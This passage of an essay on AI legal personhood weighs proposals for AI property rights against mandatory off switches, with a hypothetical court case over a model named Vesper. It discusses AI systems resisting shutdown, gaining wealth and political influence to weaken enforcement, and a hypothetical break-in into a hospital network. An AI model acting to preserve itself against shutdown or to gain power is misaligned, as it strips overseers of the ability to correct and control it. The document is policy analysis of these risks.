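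Humans must also have something to sell. They could still sell their labor even if AI systems became better at every task, because a system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work. But if the system were short of energy, which people also need, it would have a reason to stop supplying them.

### The "rights monster"

Hoel and Aguirre reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that almost any rights for AI, including the right to operate as a company run only by machines, would lead towards a "rights monster" that takes power away from humans. They consider Delaware's plan an example because it would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) expects people, companies and AI systems themselves to mount a substantial campaign for AI personhood soon.

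Salib and Goldstein's proposal seems especially vulnerable to this objection. An AI system that could own property and make contracts could buy more computers, hire people to act for it and pay for political campaigns. Each step might be lawful and even profitable for the humans involved.

Salib and Goldstein agree that rights could make an AI system more powerful, but they argue that rights make little difference to a weak system, which humans can control anyway, or to an overwhelmingly strong one, which does not need to trade. In their model, a system between these extremes will attack if it has no rights, so granting rights can at worst postpone the conflict. They admit that the later conflict could be worse, because the system might have used its wealth to become unbeatable.

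To reduce that danger, they would deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private. They would also bar the systems from buying weapons or political influence, and might require them to keep records and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system gain power, even if it had done no harm yet. They want humans to develop better ways to shut down AI systems, because even an unreliable off switch would make an attack riskier.

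Someone who agreed with Hoel and Aguirre could reply that these duties work only while humans can enforce them, and that a rich AI system would have the motive and the means to weaken enforcement. Hoel and Aguirre recommend instead that every AI system be registered and controlled by a human, and that its decisions be readable in court, so that nobody can use it to avoid liability. They also want developers to design systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which would remove one reason for granting them rights.

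Much of the disagreement is about how AI systems would behave without rights. If a capable AI system will fight to avoid being shut down, offering it something to lose makes sense. If developers can build useful systems that accept shutdown, property rights would create a needless danger. Salib and Goldstein say that a ban on dangerous systems might be wise if it were feasible, but they doubt that it is. Their evidence that trade promotes peace comes from humans, who can't copy themselves within hours as an AI system could. They cite lower religious violence in Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

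The slippery-slope argument also has weaknesses. Foreign companies have long had contract and property rights in the United States without gaining the vote. But an AI system wouldn't need the vote if it could become rich enough to influence voters. The game-theoretic model gives good reason to doubt that a right against deletion alone would make anyone safer, but much weaker reason to let AI systems own property. Governments have also become more cautious. The European Parliament suggested "electronic personality" for robots in 2017, but Alexander and colleagues point out that more recent official reports warn against treating AI as human.

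### Halting without deleting

Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even an AI system with the rights of a natural person could lawfully be subject to a mandatory off switch. They are answering critics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fear that rights would stop people from shutting down dangerous systems. They don't think today's systems qualify as persons, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that do.

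They distinguish an off switch, which stops a system but saves its weights and working state, from a kill switch, which destroys it. In their view, switching a system off restricts its liberty but doesn't end its existence. The law already allows governments to restrict people's liberty for public safety, through quarantine, detention before trial and compulsory psychiatric care. An American court would weigh the system's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest, as the Supreme Court did for disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

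In their scheme, a trusted monitoring AI without rights of its own would halt a dangerous system at once. A board of humans and AI systems would then review the case, with someone representing the halted system. If the board kept it switched off, further reviews would follow at regular intervals, and the government might have to prove each time that no safe way of restarting it had been found. Permanent deletion would be possible only after something like a criminal trial, if at all.

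This order of events fits the 35-second problem well, because the hearing comes after the halt. But an emergency stop may not leave time to save the working state, in which case it isn't fully reversible. Alexander and Simon also concede that a permanent suspension amounts to deletion.

They are less convincing about companies run by AI, which they say pose no off-switch problem because a state can dissolve any company it has created. Dissolving a company doesn't stop its software. The state would have to find the computers and have someone switch them off, which LoPucki feared it couldn't do.

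They also think that an AI system would be more willing to accept being switched off if the law guaranteed that it would survive. Salib and Goldstein might object that humans could take this right back too. The objection is weaker here than it was for rights that reduce how much work humans can get out of an AI system, because storing an AI system as a file costs very little and humans would gain little by breaking the promise. It is less clear how much the system would value the promise. A system that wanted to find prime numbers, for example, might not care about being preserved if it never ran again.

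American courts are a long way from hearing such claims, but judges could use the same distinction when people sue over a model. A judge could order Northgate to keep Vesper's weights but let the company halt the model, which would prevent the irreparable loss with little burden on Northgate. Anthropic already voluntarily keeps the weights of its retired public models. The order would also preserve evidence for a trial, but it wouldn't give the Fellowship its daily consultations. If Vesper could design pathogens, the judge would have to decide whether keeping the weights was safe enough, even in a secure vault.

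An order that forbade both deleting and halting Vesper would give the Fellowship everything it wanted, but it would be dangerous. An engineer who saw Vesper breaking into a hospital's network would have to choose between letting it continue and risking punishment for contempt of court. She might call a lawyer first, and by then the damage could be done. A company that had agreed to such terms also couldn't take part in Delaware's trial, since each participant has to be able to terminate its AI agent.

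If a court wanted to protect the members' access, it could let Northgate halt Vesper without asking anyone whenever Northgate saw a safety reason. Northgate would have to save the working state if there was time, tell the Fellowship within a day, and keep the weights. The members could then ask for a hearing on restarting Vesper. If Northgate had stopped Vesper because of a break-in, the members would probably have to wait until the engineers had fixed the problem. If Northgate had stopped Vesper to save money, the judge could order Northgate to switch it back on.
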